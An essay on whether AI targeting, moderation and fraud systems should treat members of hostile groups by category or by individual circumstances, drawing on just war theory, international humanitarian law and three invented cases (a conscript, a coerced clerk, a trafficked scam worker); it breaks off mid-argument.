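# Whether AI agents should reason about the individual circumstances of adversaries

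## Conscripts, coerced members and what a machine is asked to decide

Armies, internet platforms and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help identify people who act against them, such as enemy fighters, propagandists for banned organisations and fraudsters. Much of this software is decision support, which ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. Some of it consists of AI agents, which take or recommend actions in a chain of steps, with varying amounts of human approval. The people these systems target are adversaries, meaning anyone who acts for a group hostile to the side the system serves, or whom that side counts as part of such a group.

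The members of a hostile group may not all be there by choice. An army may include both volunteers and conscripts, whom the law compels to serve. A criminal network may include coerced members, who are kept there by threats, captivity or trafficking. Any long list of members will also include some people who do not belong on it. A designer can respond with category judgment, which treats people according to their membership of the group regardless of their history, or with individual judgment, which treats them according to their own acts, knowledge, choices and constraints. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over this choice, but mostly about human soldiers and courts, and there is no settled literature yet on which kind of judgment an AI system should use.

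### The conscript, the clerk and the scam worker

Three invented cases give the problem some detail.

A state that has invaded its neighbour conscripts a twenty-two-year-old man, who faces prison if he ignores the call-up. Four months later he is holding a trench in a war he thinks is stupid. He has fired his rifle twice, both times high. An enemy drone films the trench, and software marks the people in the video for an operator.

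A clerk keeps the register of births and deaths in a town that an armed group has governed for six years. The group has also told him to run the office's social media page, so he posts opening hours, burial notices and, every Friday, the group's communiqué. Nobody has told him what would happen if he refused, and he has not tried to find out. A foreign platform bans the group and anyone who posts on its behalf.

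Suppose a woman answers an advertisement for customer-service work abroad. Her employers take her passport, lock her in a guarded compound (such places exist) and make her write affectionate messages to strangers until they put money into a fake investment site. Guards beat workers who miss their targets. A bank's fraud system flags the accounts that receive the money.

### Member, threat, liable, to blame

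People who argue about conscripts and captives often answer one of four questions and assume they have answered the rest: whether a person is a member of the hostile group, whether he poses a threat, whether he is liable to be harmed, and whether he is to blame.

The terms for keeping them apart come largely from just war theory, the branch of ethics that tries to justify some wars while limiting how anyone fights them. Its first half, the justice of going to war (*jus ad bellum*), concerns the war as a whole, including whether it has a just cause and whether a less harmful way of securing that cause remains. Its second half, the justice of conduct in war (*jus in bello*), concerns particular acts within the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists three traditional rules for this half: never target civilians; cause them no side-effect harm out of proportion to the military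 goal; and choose the least harmful means feasible. All three protect civilians and place no limit on killing soldiers, so the conscript's reasons for being in the trench are irrelevant to them.

Membership in war depends mostly on status. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar counts as combatants the members of the armed forces of a group at war, together with people who directly participate in hostilities or have a continuous combat function. A conscript meets this definition however he came to serve. The clerk is much harder to classify, because he works for the group's administration rather than its fighters, and posting a communiqué is only weakly a form of participation. Lazar admits that the boundaries are vague and does not try to settle them. A platform may define membership far more broadly than the law of war does, so its moderators may count someone as a member whom an army would consider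 a civilian.

Whether someone poses a threat depends on what will happen if nobody stops him, and members differ a good deal in the threat they pose. The encyclopedia's entry on war cites the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 25 per cent of the Allied troops who had the chance to shoot during the Second World War ever did. Historians have disputed the figure, but the entry's wider point, that many soldiers add little to the danger their side poses because of fear, disgust, principle or ineptitude, does not depend on it. The conscript who fires high may be one of them, but the soldiers opposite cannot know that, and he could lower his aim tomorrow. Someone who can pose no threat himself may also be responsible for many, as Lazar (2017) suggests in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* with the example of Osama bin Laden in his villa in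 Abbottabad.

Liability is the technical term of the four. A person is liable to a harm if they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in that way, so the harm does not wrong them. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes this from desert. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when everyone could live. If he is merely liable to be killed, killing him needs some further purpose, such as saving the person he is about to shoot. McMahan writes about killing, but he notes that liability extends to lesser harms and that much of his argument generalises. So it is reasonable to ask whether the clerk is liable to lose his account, or the scam worker to have a payment frozen, though McMahan discusses neither kind of case. Liability is always to a particular harm, so the scam worker may well be liable to have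 her messages blocked but not at all liable to imprisonment.

Philosophers disagree about whether conscripts are liable to be killed. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) set the terms of the modern debate, held that all soldiers lose their right to life by fighting, since each has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". This is part of his case for the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whether or not their cause is just. But a conscript whose only alternative was prison can hardly be said to have allowed this. Walzer's critics also question whether being dangerous is enough to forfeit the right to life. As Lazar notes, the Kurdish Peshmerga fighters who set out to rescue Yazidis from genocide were a danger to the men carrying it out, but it is hard to believe that they thereby lost any right against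 those men. McMahan instead bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, so a conscript's liability depends on whether his war is just and on his part in it.

The word "innocent" has helped to blur the distinction between threat and liability. McMahan (2012), in *War*, points out that traditional theorists use it both for people who pose no threat and for people who have done nothing to lose their rights, and then move from the first sense to the second. A data field labelled "hostile" in a targeting system can lead to the same mistake, because an engineer may fill it with evidence about threat and an operator may read it as a finding about liability.

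### Why an excuse does not end the argument

The vocabulary of blame comes from criminal law. Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for a wrong. A justification is a good enough reason for the act, whereas an excuse, such as ignorance or a threat, lowers the blame without making the act right. Duress is a threat serious enough to count as an excuse for what a person does under it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* describes an intruder who bursts into a woman's house and threatens to shoot her unless she shoots a third person, which she does. She had no justification, because the victim's right to life defeats her reasons for saving her own life, but she may still have an excuse. On the account the entry favours, which it takes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, her plea is that she chose to shoot in order to avoid a terrible harm, and lived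 up to what others could reasonably expect of a person in her predicament. A plea of insanity, by contrast, would be that she was unable to think or choose. Assessing a plea of duress therefore requires finding out what the threat was, and then judging how much resistance anyone could fairly demand in the face of it. The scam worker easily meets this standard, but it is debatable whether the clerk does, since nobody has openly threatened the clerk.

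Duress probably clears a conscript of most of the blame. McMahan treats duress and uncertainty about the facts as excuses, and the encyclopedia's entry on war reports that most philosophers think many soldiers on the unjust side are not to blame for the injustice of their wars. But a conscript's excuse does not by itself require the soldiers he is fighting to hold their fire. Criminal law permits self-defence against an excused attacker and forbids it against a justified one. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* explains this with the case of an insane assailant, whose force remains unlawful although he has an excuse. McMahan's *War* describes Roman guards who drag two men into the Colosseum and promise to kill both unless one kills the other. Neither man is to blame, and it seems that each may try to kill the other. McMahan adds that real soldiers are usually not in this position, since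 one side's aims are normally unjust.

Changing one fact at a time in the trench case makes the separation clearer. If the young man had volunteered with enthusiasm, he would still be a member and just as much of a threat, but he would be more to blame. If his country were the one being invaded, he would be just as dangerous to the soldiers opposite, but he would be fighting with justification, and on McMahan's account he would not be liable at all. If he were lying in the trench unconscious with fever, he would still be a member but would threaten nobody, and this is the only one of the three changes that the drone's video would show.

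### What the software does, and who can undo it

A system can perform four functions when assessing people: recognise (this figure is carrying a rifle, this post shows the group's emblem), rank (this account is more likely than that one to be fraudulent), recommend (strike, suspend, freeze) and act on its own output. Recognition can help establish whether someone is a member and, less reliably, whether they are a threat. Ranking requires a score, and the designer picks one of the four questions, knowingly or not, by deciding what that score measures.

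In war, most attention has gone to the difference between AI that recommends and AI that acts. A report on military AI from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select a target and apply force, from decision-support systems, and recommends that states consider whether the support systems need their own international process. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that decision-support systems are fully integrated into armed conflicts and are used mainly for planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. Humans remain legally responsible for the use of force, as the ICRC stresses in its guidance on military AI.

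Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, erodes the judgment that human approval is supposed to provide. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports the same worry, framed in terms of speed, from a Washington hearing in September. An operator who is struggling to confirm that someone is a soldier will not also consider whether he is a conscript.

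In moderation and fraud control, the order is usually reversed, and the software acts before a human reviews the case. A platform's classifier may remove a post within seconds, and a human reviews the removal if the user appeals. A bank's system may hold a payment automatically, and an analyst then decides whether to close the account or report its holder.

| Setting | Where a human typically approves | If the system wrongly harms | If the system wrongly spares | Can anyone undo the harm? |
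|---|---|---|---|---|
| War (the conscript) | Before the strike, perhaps with little time | He dies or loses a limb | He kills a soldier or a civilian | No |
| Online moderation (the clerk) | Often on appeal, after removal | He loses his page, the town its notices | The group's message spreads | Mostly, by restoring the account |
| Fraud (the scam worker) | After an automatic hold, before a report to the police | Guards punish her for the lost income, or a court convicts her | Victims lose their savings | A hold, yes; a conviction or a beating, hardly |

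The stakes are highest in war, but whether a decision can be reversed depends as much on the action as on the setting. An army that keeps a drone over the trench for another hour has done nothing irreversible to the conscript, while a bank that gives the scam worker's name to a prosecutor may have done something that can't be undone. Arguments based on the finality of killing therefore apply to some decisions about fraud but not to others.

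Timing also determines whether the person can speak for himself. According to the encyclopedia's entry on criminal law, a court may convict without proof that the defendant was free of duress if no evidence of duress has come up. That is tolerable partly because the defendant is in the room and can bring it up. The conscript can't do that before the strike. The clerk may get an appeal form, but writing "they made me do it" on an account that the group can read could put him in serious danger. The scam worker can't appeal freely either, because his captors control the phone.

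### Four positions

There are broadly four answers to what an AI system should do about people like these.

One view is that an AI agent should treat all members of a hostile group alike, because a rule that everyone can apply and check protects more people than hasty, poor judgments about individuals.

On a rival view based on rights, people lose their protection only through their own actions, so a system that has evidence about a person's conduct, knowledge and constraints ought to use it.

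Others would keep machines out of these judgments entirely because they believe only a human may decide who is liable or to blame. Guyot and Moyes (2026) take a similar position on war in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, where they call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist.

The remaining answer is a one-way rule. The system may delay, soften or redirect what it does to someone if it sees signs of coercion, but it may never treat a person more harshly because of anything it infers about their circumstances.

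## The case for judging by category

An army may attack enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers. Lawyers call this status-based targeting, and it is the best-developed example of treating all members of a hostile group alike. Some of its defenders think that soldiers, including conscripts, lose their right not to be attacked. Others doubt this but think fewer people will die if the rule doesn't depend on whether soldiers have lost that right.

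### How soldiers lose their immunity

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, starts from each individual's right not to be attacked, which he thinks a person can lose only through some act of their own. By fighting, soldiers give up their claim to life and liberty, "whatever their private hopes and intentions", even though they have committed no crime. In return they gain what Walzer calls war rights, which allow them to kill enemy soldiers and require the enemy to spare them if they surrender.

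Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides may try to kill each other, whether or not their cause is just, because neither side's soldiers are criminals for taking part. They are not responsible for the war, since whether to fight it is the king's business. Walzer quotes the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who argued that no state would be safe if its subjects would serve only once they were satisfied that the war was just. Many recruits are also so young that they hardly make a moral decision. A soldier who thinks about the men in the opposite trench will therefore recognise them as "poor sods, just like me".

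Walzer supports this with the case of Erwin Rommel, the German general who burned Hitler's order to kill enemy soldiers found behind the German lines. Walzer argues that praising Rommel for this makes sense only if we do not also blame him for Hitler's war. If he were to blame for the war, he would be like a man who breaks into a house and murders some of the family but spares the grandmother. The chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg took the opposite view, and compared killing in an illegal war to the murders of a robber band. Walzer wavers a little, because he sympathises with General Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general because the man had fought for Hitler at all. Barry and Christie point out in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that nobody can consistently share Eisenhower's reaction and also believe that a soldier's cause never counts against him.

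Conscription both helps and hurts the argument. It is one of Walzer's main reasons for thinking soldiers blameless, since he assumes that nearly all of them would be somewhere else if they could. But if a conscript had so little choice, it is hard to see what he did to lose his rights. Barry and Christie observe that Walzer's argument requires the combatant to be a responsible agent as well as an innocent victim, because a wholly innocent man would keep his immunity. Walzer claims that the conscript has still allowed himself to become dangerous, but this does little to help. His better argument is that attacking a civilian in effect forces him into the war, whereas a conscript's own state has already forced him into it, so the enemy who shoots at him does not repeat that wrong. This seems right, but it does not explain why being forced into the war should make it permissible to kill him.

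### The soldier in the bath

Walzer tests his view on five stories from soldiers' memoirs and letters. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, sees a German taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He dislikes the idea of shooting a naked man, so he hands the rifle to his sergeant, who kills the German. George Orwell, in Spain, holds his fire when a man runs along a parapet clutching his trousers, because he had come to shoot "Fascists" and this is visibly a fellow creature. The Italian lieutenant Emilio Lussu has an Austrian officer in his sights, watches him light a cigarette, and wants one too. Lussu doesn't shoot, and when he asks his corporal whether he will, the corporal refuses as well. Wilfred Owen's company lets a German run towards them because he looks too funny to kill. At Anzio, in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan has his men scare off a German wandering about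 enjoying the sunrise. A sergeant objects that they should have killed him, since he could now tell his friends where the trenches were.

Walzer thinks these Germans and Austrians have not regained their right to life, though they seem to have. The men who held their fire were being kind, because the rules permitted them to shoot. A bathing soldier still belongs to a class of people whom the state trains, arms and orders to fight, even if he isn't fighting at that moment.

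Armies have tried to write exceptions into the rule. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them in. Walzer says that arrangements confining killing to open battle have never been stable, because they favour the larger and better-equipped army and the weaker side refuses to keep to them. An exception for conscripts would probably be unstable too, since it would favour whichever side conscripts more of its soldiers.

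Even for Walzer, the people who may be attacked are not exactly the members of the army. He allows attacks on workers in a tank factory while they are at work, but not in their homes. Workers who process army rations may not be attacked, because soldiers need food as human beings, even in peacetime. The town clerk is surely closer to the ration workers.

### What an attacker has to find out

International law has nearly the same rule. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, published by the ICRC as the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Some states, including the United States, have never ratified it, but they accept its basic distinction between soldiers and civilians. The Protocol applies equally to both sides, whatever they are fighting for. Five of its articles govern what an enemy may do to the conscript in the trench.

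| Article | Rule | For the conscript |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Members of the armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains, are combatants and may take a direct part in hostilities | He is a combatant, however he came to serve |
| 48 | Armies must always distinguish combatants from civilians, and direct operations only against military objectives | The enemy may aim at him |
| 50 | A civilian is, roughly, anyone outside the armed forces; in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian | Doubt about whether he is a soldier protects him, but doubt about whether he is a willing one does not |
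| 51 | Nobody may make civilians the object of attack, except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and indiscriminate attacks are unlawful | This protects the villagers near the trench |
| 41 | Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, clear surrender, or wounds or sickness that leave him unable to defend himself | The permission to attack him ends, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape |

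These articles do not require an attacker to ask whether a soldier is fighting willingly. A post on targeting national leaders in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a series on the law of the war in Ukraine, states that even a head of state may be attacked only if he is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities. *When you have to shoot, shoot*, an article in the ICRC's law journal, describes combatants as legitimate targets solely because of their status. It adds that, apart from restrictions on weapons and methods, the law gives no positive guidance on limiting force to spare combatants' lives.

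Lawyers do take coercion seriously in other contexts. *War and Coercion*, a law review article, explains that compelling prisoners of war, or civilians in occupied territory, to serve in hostile forces is a war crime. Yet a state may conscript its own citizens even for an illegal war of aggression, a combination the article calls morally incoherent. Zwanenburg, in *Ukraine Symposium*, described forced conscription in eastern Ukraine in 2022 that seemed large-scale and systematic. A man whom the separatist authorities seized and sent to the front may well have been the victim of a war crime, but Article 43 contains no exception for him, and Ukrainian soldiers could lawfully shoot him.

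Surrender and incapacity work differently, because an attacker can often see them. Article 41 also covers anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so choosing not to look is no defence. How much he should notice depends on the information reasonably available to him. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear a wounded man scream, with a helicopter crew who can't. A drone that hovers over the trench for ten minutes may show its operator more than the helicopter crew saw. If so, he should find it harder to plead ignorance of a man lying there unconscious with fever.

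The rule about surrender helps to explain the rest. A soldier who surrenders makes a promise at gunpoint, and in war that promise binds him, though it would not in peacetime. Walzer notes that a prisoner may try to escape but commits murder if he kills a guard to do so. Being forced into the army does not exempt a soldier from attack, and being forced to surrender does not cancel his surrender. In both cases his status depends on whether he is still fighting, which his enemies have some hope of knowing.

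### Why ignoring desert may protect more people

One can defend this rule without believing that the conscript has lost any rights. Lazar, in *Just War Theory*, calls people who do this institutionalists. Some treat the laws of war as a kind of contract. Others judge the laws by their long-term effects, and he lists Janina Dill, Henry Shue and Jeremy Waldron among them.

The case starts from how little a soldier knows. Dill stresses that he is forced to choose between shooting and perhaps being shot, without the knowledge that would settle the choice. He may be wrong about whether his own war is just, and no court will decide that in time to help him. He also can't tell whether the man opposite is eager, deceived or terrified. He would therefore not know how to follow a rule that allowed him to shoot only people who were liable to be killed.

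Even if he did know, the harm would not match the fault. Of two men who are equally wrong to join a war, one may go home unhurt and the other paralysed. Institutionalists conclude that rules for fighting cannot give individuals what they deserve and should aim instead to reduce the total harm. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, states that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. An army that can win this way has no need to attack anyone else, so the law can forbid attacks on everyone outside the armed forces and still expect armies to obey it.

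Judging by category has a serious drawback, which is that it leaves soldiers' rights unprotected. Institutionalists should admit this, and the careful ones do. They hold that the law does not forbid killing conscripts, but that this does not make the killing just. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), President Zelenskyy said 43,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed in three years of war, while United Nations monitors had verified 12,340 civilian deaths, though the true civilian figure is likely higher.

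A flat rule against attacking civilians may still be justified even if it spares some who are liable to attack. Suppose a town has 10,000 civilians, of whom 200 are liable because they have done so much to promote an unjust war, and an army has a test for finding them that is right 95 per cent of the time. The test will pick out 190 of the 200, but also 490 of the other 9,800, so about seven in ten of the people on the army's list will be innocent. The flat rule saves all 490, though it also spares the 190.

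This arithmetic only counts against rules that add targets. A rule that kept civilians off limits and also spared some conscripts would put none of those 490 people in danger, so institutionalists need a different argument against it. They argue that armies will ignore any rule that leaves them no way to win. If most of the enemy's soldiers are conscripts, and soldiers had to look for signs of reluctance before firing, they might take heavy losses, and the enemy would quickly learn to fake the signs. The soldiers would soon abandon the rule, and perhaps other rules too. This prediction about how people behave under fire is more convincing for infantry in a trench than for an operator watching a screen forty miles away.

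### What changes when a machine applies the rule

Institutionalists have mostly had human soldiers in mind, but parts of their argument apply even better to software. An engineer can write down a category rule, such as "attack only people in enemy uniform, inside this area, who are neither surrendering nor incapacitated." Testers can run the system on thousands of labelled images and count how often it mistakes a farmer for a soldier. After a strike, an investigator can check the log to find which condition the software got wrong.

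Testing the software and investigating its mistakes are much harder if its rule depends on whether a soldier is willing to fight. Testers would need a large set of images of soldiers whose real attitudes were known, and it is hard to imagine where they would get one. If the software wrongly classified a man as an eager volunteer and he was killed, an investigator might never be able to prove the error.

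*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that reliable systems tend to fail in predictable ways. Its example is an anti-tank weapon that may mistake heavy construction vehicles for armour. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or use it near one only when the target is important enough to justify the risk. Nobody could plan around a system whose errors depended on its assessment of each person's state of mind. But a fixed rule repeats its mistakes. If the software can't recognise a certain medical badge, every copy will fail in the same way until somebody notices.

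But using machines also weakens one of the institutionalists' premises. The soldier's choice is forced because he may die if he waits. A drone has no life to lose, and its operator is usually far from the man in the trench, so the operator can often watch for longer and learn more. Waiting may still endanger the troops whom that man could shoot tomorrow, and the operator cannot learn by watching whose cause is just. Still, lack of time excuses the operator less than it excuses the infantryman, so it is a weaker argument for category judgment by machine.

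### A permission to attack is not a duty to attack

Even if status-based targeting is the right law, it settles only whom an army may legally attack. Lazar imagines a society where assault is so common that the only way to reduce deaths is to permit every assault short of murder. It might be wise to keep that law, but it would not make assaulting someone right. He reports that most revisionists, the philosophers who reject the moral equality of combatants, take this view of the laws of war. They would leave the laws alone, for fear of undermining them, and ask soldiers to do better than the laws require.

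The institutional argument does not support killing every soldier within range either. It permits killing to defeat an army, and many killings do little to achieve that. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which proved to be a very bad measure. ICRC guidance asks attackers to avoid unnecessary force even against lawful targets, although *When you have to shoot, shoot* calls that part of the guidance controversial.

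In Walzer's five stories, soldiers were permitted to shoot but not required to, so somebody could hold his fire. That restraint can easily fail. Graves had scruples about shooting, so he passed the rifle to a sergeant who had none, or at least none that stopped him. An operator who works from a list of every lawful target in the area, with the easiest at the top, is in some danger of shooting as readily as the sergeant did. Designers can avoid this by having the software assess separately whether the law permits a strike and whether the strike would achieve anything. A commander could then leave the bathing soldier alone because killing him would not help, without anyone having to judge his character or his reasons for enlisting.

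### The conscript never agreed

Judging soldiers by category would have a simple moral basis if they consented to the risk of attack. Thomas Hurka argues that by volunteering, soldiers freely accept that the enemy may kill them. He leaves open whether those who join under coercion have the same status. Barry and Christie reply that his argument would cover only wars between volunteer armies, and that taking a risk is not the same as agreeing to be attacked, just as someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood has not agreed to be mugged.

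Yitzhak Benbaji's version does not require an explicit decision. He compares soldiers to boxers, who waive their right not to be hit when they enter the ring and gain the right to hit back. He thinks soldiers tacitly accept the rules of war because those rules are fair and benefit everyone who fights under them. But boxers sign contracts and can choose not to fight. For soldiers, as Barry and Christie point out, the alternative to these rules is indiscriminate war rather than peace, so we can infer little from their acceptance, especially if they were conscripted.

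Lazar has a more modest proposal. Armed forces exist partly to draw fire away from civilians, so in effect soldiers tell the enemy: you should not be fighting at all, but if you must, fight us. He treats this as a very limited waiver, which makes killing soldiers less objectionable than killing civilians without making it harmless. It suits the conscript slightly better than Hurka's argument does, because it depends on what armies are for. Even so, somebody else put him in the role. (Some philosophers also doubt that soldiers who waive their rights against human enemies thereby waive them against machines.)

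Another way to count the conscript as a legitimate target is to appeal to group membership instead of consent. Barry and Christie describe Noam Zohar's view that war is a confrontation between nations, so soldiers on the aggressor's side are legitimate targets even when they are morally innocent. They object that this would make a target of someone who was secretly sabotaging the aggressor's war effort. The conscript who deliberately fires high is also sabotaging it, in a small way. Saba Bazargan, who also gives weight to membership, exempts ineffective soldiers who serve under severe duress, and this might well cover the conscript. But applying that exemption would require examining individuals, which judging by category was supposed to avoid.

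None of these arguments gives a convincing reason to think that the conscript has lost his rights. The case for treating him like any other soldier therefore has to rest mainly on the institutional argument, and is only as strong as that argument's claims about what would happen under a different rule.

### Groups without uniforms

Those claims depend a good deal on uniforms. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats fighters who wear no distinctive dress as a harder case than regular troops, and such fighters are common in civil wars and insurgencies. Without uniforms, an attacker has to infer membership from behaviour, contacts or location. The attacker is still judging by category, but this now involves much of the guesswork that made individual judgment look dangerous.

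Membership is even less clear outside war. Armies at war know roughly who is a soldier because each side enrols its own. A banned organisation may publish no list of members, so a government or a platform draws one up, and the people on it may not know they are listed or may disagree that they belong. The clerk might describe himself as a municipal employee. The scam worker's membership is unclear because the people she works for are also holding her prisoner.

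The soldier's status also gives him benefits that the clerk and the scam worker lack. He may lawfully fight, the enemy may not punish him merely for having fought, and he can make himself safe by surrendering. The clerk gets no such privileges when a platform counts him as a member, and he has no recognised way to resign. The scam worker can stop sending messages only if she is willing to be beaten. Judging soldiers by category is tolerable partly because they get these benefits in exchange, so the rule is harder to defend for people who get none.

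The advantage of a rule that engineers can specify and test does carry over, but such a rule need not be about membership. A platform could remove the armed group's communiqués, whoever posts them, and leave everything else up. It would remove the clerk's Friday posts but keep his burial notices. Auditors could check how the platform applied this rule at least as easily as they could check a ban on members.

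## The case for judging individuals

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that liability to attack depends on responsibility for an unjust threat. If so, soldiers on opposite sides of a war are rarely moral equals. Soldiers who fight for a just cause keep their right to life, but their enemies usually lose theirs and are not entitled to shoot back merely because they are under fire.

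### Why the cause matters

The argument starts from ordinary self-defence. McMahan points out in *Child Soldiers* (2006) that if a man attacks you without justification and you fight back, you become dangerous to him, but that does not entitle him to kill you.

Lazar finds another argument simpler and more convincing. The laws of war permit an army to kill civilians as a side effect if the military gain is large enough. But when the jihadist group Daesh captured Mosul, its victory was an evil, so it could not justify any innocent deaths. Soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no good to weigh against the civilian deaths they cause, however carefully they fight.

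McMahan argues that responsibility matters more than dangerousness. He imagines a poisoner who slips a man a drug that makes him obey any order, then orders him to kill a stranger. The stranger can save herself by killing either man. Nearly everyone would choose to kill the poisoner, although he isn't the one attacking her. McMahan goes further and claims that the drugged man is not liable at all, so killing him is as hard to justify as killing a bystander. He admits that this conflicts with common sense, including his own.

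However, McMahan's account requires little responsibility. Lazar (2010) explains in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that a person need only have made a voluntary choice that they could have known might contribute to an unjust threat. A gunsmith who legally sells a pistol without knowing that the customer plans to shoot his former boss is blameless but minimally responsible for the shooting. McMahan used to think that liability required blame. According to Lazar, he gave up this view because so many soldiers in unjust wars are blameless that the requirement might have made a just war impossible to fight.

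Liability also comes in degrees. In one of Lazar's illustrations, a thief reaches for your vase, and you could either break a bottle over his head or tackle him. Both are certain to work, but tackling him would leave you bruised. You may use the bottle if he is fully to blame, but you should accept the bruise if he is only minimally responsible. McMahan calls this requirement narrow proportionality, and it is the main way excuses affect what one may do to a person.

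### What excuses change

Betz (2011), in *Review of "Killing in War"*, discusses the three kinds of excuse McMahan considers: duress, ignorance and diminished responsibility. McMahan thinks they usually reduce a soldier's blame without eliminating it.

He takes duress to include conscription, poverty and the fear of shaming one's family. He discounts it mainly because democracies don't punish refusers very harshly. Lazar replies that democracies mostly fight states that do. Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion in both Gulf wars. This seems a good reply, and it suggests that many conscripts deserve little or no blame.

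But McMahan can grant all of this and still hold that they are liable. Suppose the conscript in the trench would have faced a firing squad, rather than prison, if he had ignored the call-up. Hardly anyone would blame him for going. Yet by going he shifts the danger from himself to the people his army is invading, who did nothing to create it. If he or one of them has to die, it seems fairer that he should, because he chose to go, however hard that choice was. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, stresses that liability in this sense is a way of distributing a harm that somebody must suffer.

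On this view, duress removes liability only if it is so overwhelming that the person no longer acts as a responsible agent. Lesser duress affects how much risk others should take to spare him. McMahan's example is the first Gulf War, in which American forces faced both the elite Republican Guard and units of ordinary conscripts. He thinks the Americans should have shown the conscripts more restraint and given them more chances to surrender.

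Lazar objects that when soldiers share a risk of death, the deaths still fall on only some of them. If ten soldiers each accept a 30 per cent chance of dying to spare some conscripts, about three will die, though they were not responsible for anything. This is a serious objection to asking infantry to hold back, but a much weaker one for a drone operator, who may be risking only the drone. Under McMahan's theory, drone operators therefore have a stronger duty to hold back than infantry do.

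### The soldier who thinks his war is just

Many soldiers honestly believe that they are fighting for a just cause. In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, McMahan gives little weight to purely moral mistakes as excuses. A German soldier in 1939 who knew that Poland was no threat, but thought Germany was a superior nation entitled to Polish land, had almost no excuse. Mistakes of fact excuse more, depending on how good the soldier's evidence was and how much was at stake. The same reasonable belief might largely excuse a soldier posted to a quiet sector of a minor war, but would excuse much less if he will kill many people in support of a catastrophic cause.

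McMahan adds that a soldier who knows nothing else about his war should suspect it is unjust. At most one side can have a just cause, and often neither does, so most armies must have fought unjustly.

Lazar thinks this asks too much of a nineteen-year-old. Governments may secretly provoke an attack, conceal their aims or classify the relevant intelligence, and they produce a lot of propaganda. A young man who fears for his family may also reasonably act on weaker evidence than a neutral observer would want. If everyone refused to fight in wars that were not obviously just, some just wars would go unfought.

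Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, compares such a soldier to an employee of a firm that recovers stolen goods. The firm sometimes sends him, by mistake or through corruption, to rob the rightful owner. He would refuse if he knew, but he can't always tell. Lang thinks the employee may have an excuse when he takes part in a robbery by mistake. McMahan replies that soldiers this conscientious are probably rare, and that a full excuse would limit the force one may use against them without ending their liability.

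His position on this has changed. In *Child Soldiers* he suggests that soldiers whose evidence all supports a false belief that their cause is just may not be responsible for the threat they pose, and so may not be liable. By 2011 he holds that even fully excused soldiers are liable, because they know that by going armed into a war zone they may kill someone. The later view fits his theory better, but it makes liability depend on something nearly every soldier has done.

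### Children with rifles

Child soldiers are the hardest case for the claim that excuses seldom remove liability. In McMahan's example, armed men force an eight-year-old boy to kill his best friend in front of their village. They take him away, brutalise and indoctrinate him, and send him into battle at eleven or twelve with an automatic weapon and drugs to dull his fear. If he can no longer resist an order to fight, he resembles the drugged man in the earlier example. Shooting him would then be justifiable only as the lesser evil, and the soldiers he faces might have to accept more deaths on their own side to spare children like him.

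McMahan doubts that this is true of most child soldiers. The legal category includes seventeen-year-olds, who are not very different from nineteen-year-old recruits. Even small children bear some responsibility, which is why parents react differently when a child torments the cat than when the dog does. He concludes that child soldiers are generally liable, but much less so than adults.

It follows that when a choice between lives is unavoidable, justice does not require even one soldier on the just side to die to spare a child who is slightly responsible for attacking him. McMahan finds this harsh. He thinks mercy still gives soldiers a reason to take extra risks, because these children have already suffered terrible wrongs and have barely had a chance at life, but he is unsure whether soldiers have a duty to do so. If he is right, a system that assessed only liability would leave out one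 of the best reasons not to fire.

### When a state forces its citizens to fight

Marcela Prieto Rudolphy focuses more on the state that conscripts. In *War and Coercion*, she argues that forcing captured enemies to fight is wrong partly because they are defenceless and partly because they have no duty to kill or die for their captors. She thinks citizens often have no such duty to their own state either, so conscription is often wrong even in a lawful war. She thinks it is always wrong in a war of aggression.

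She also notes that in September 2022 Russia toughened its penalties for desertion, refusing to fight and voluntary surrender, with up to ten years in prison. Surrender is supposed to be the conscript's way out, but if he faces a prison sentence for it on returning home, his staying in the trench is weaker evidence that he wants to be there.

Prieto Rudolphy's argument concerns what the conscript's government owes him. It doesn't show that the enemy is forbidden to shoot him, since the soldiers opposite did not conscript him. It does bear on his liability in one respect, because McMahan holds that a person may escape liability if someone else is more responsible for the same threat, and the officials who sent the conscript are surely more responsible than he is. But this difference in responsibility helps the soldiers opposite only if they can stop the attack by acting against the officials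 instead, which they usually can't do from a trench.

### The responsibility dilemma

Lazar argues that McMahan's theory leads either to pacifism or to something close to total war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

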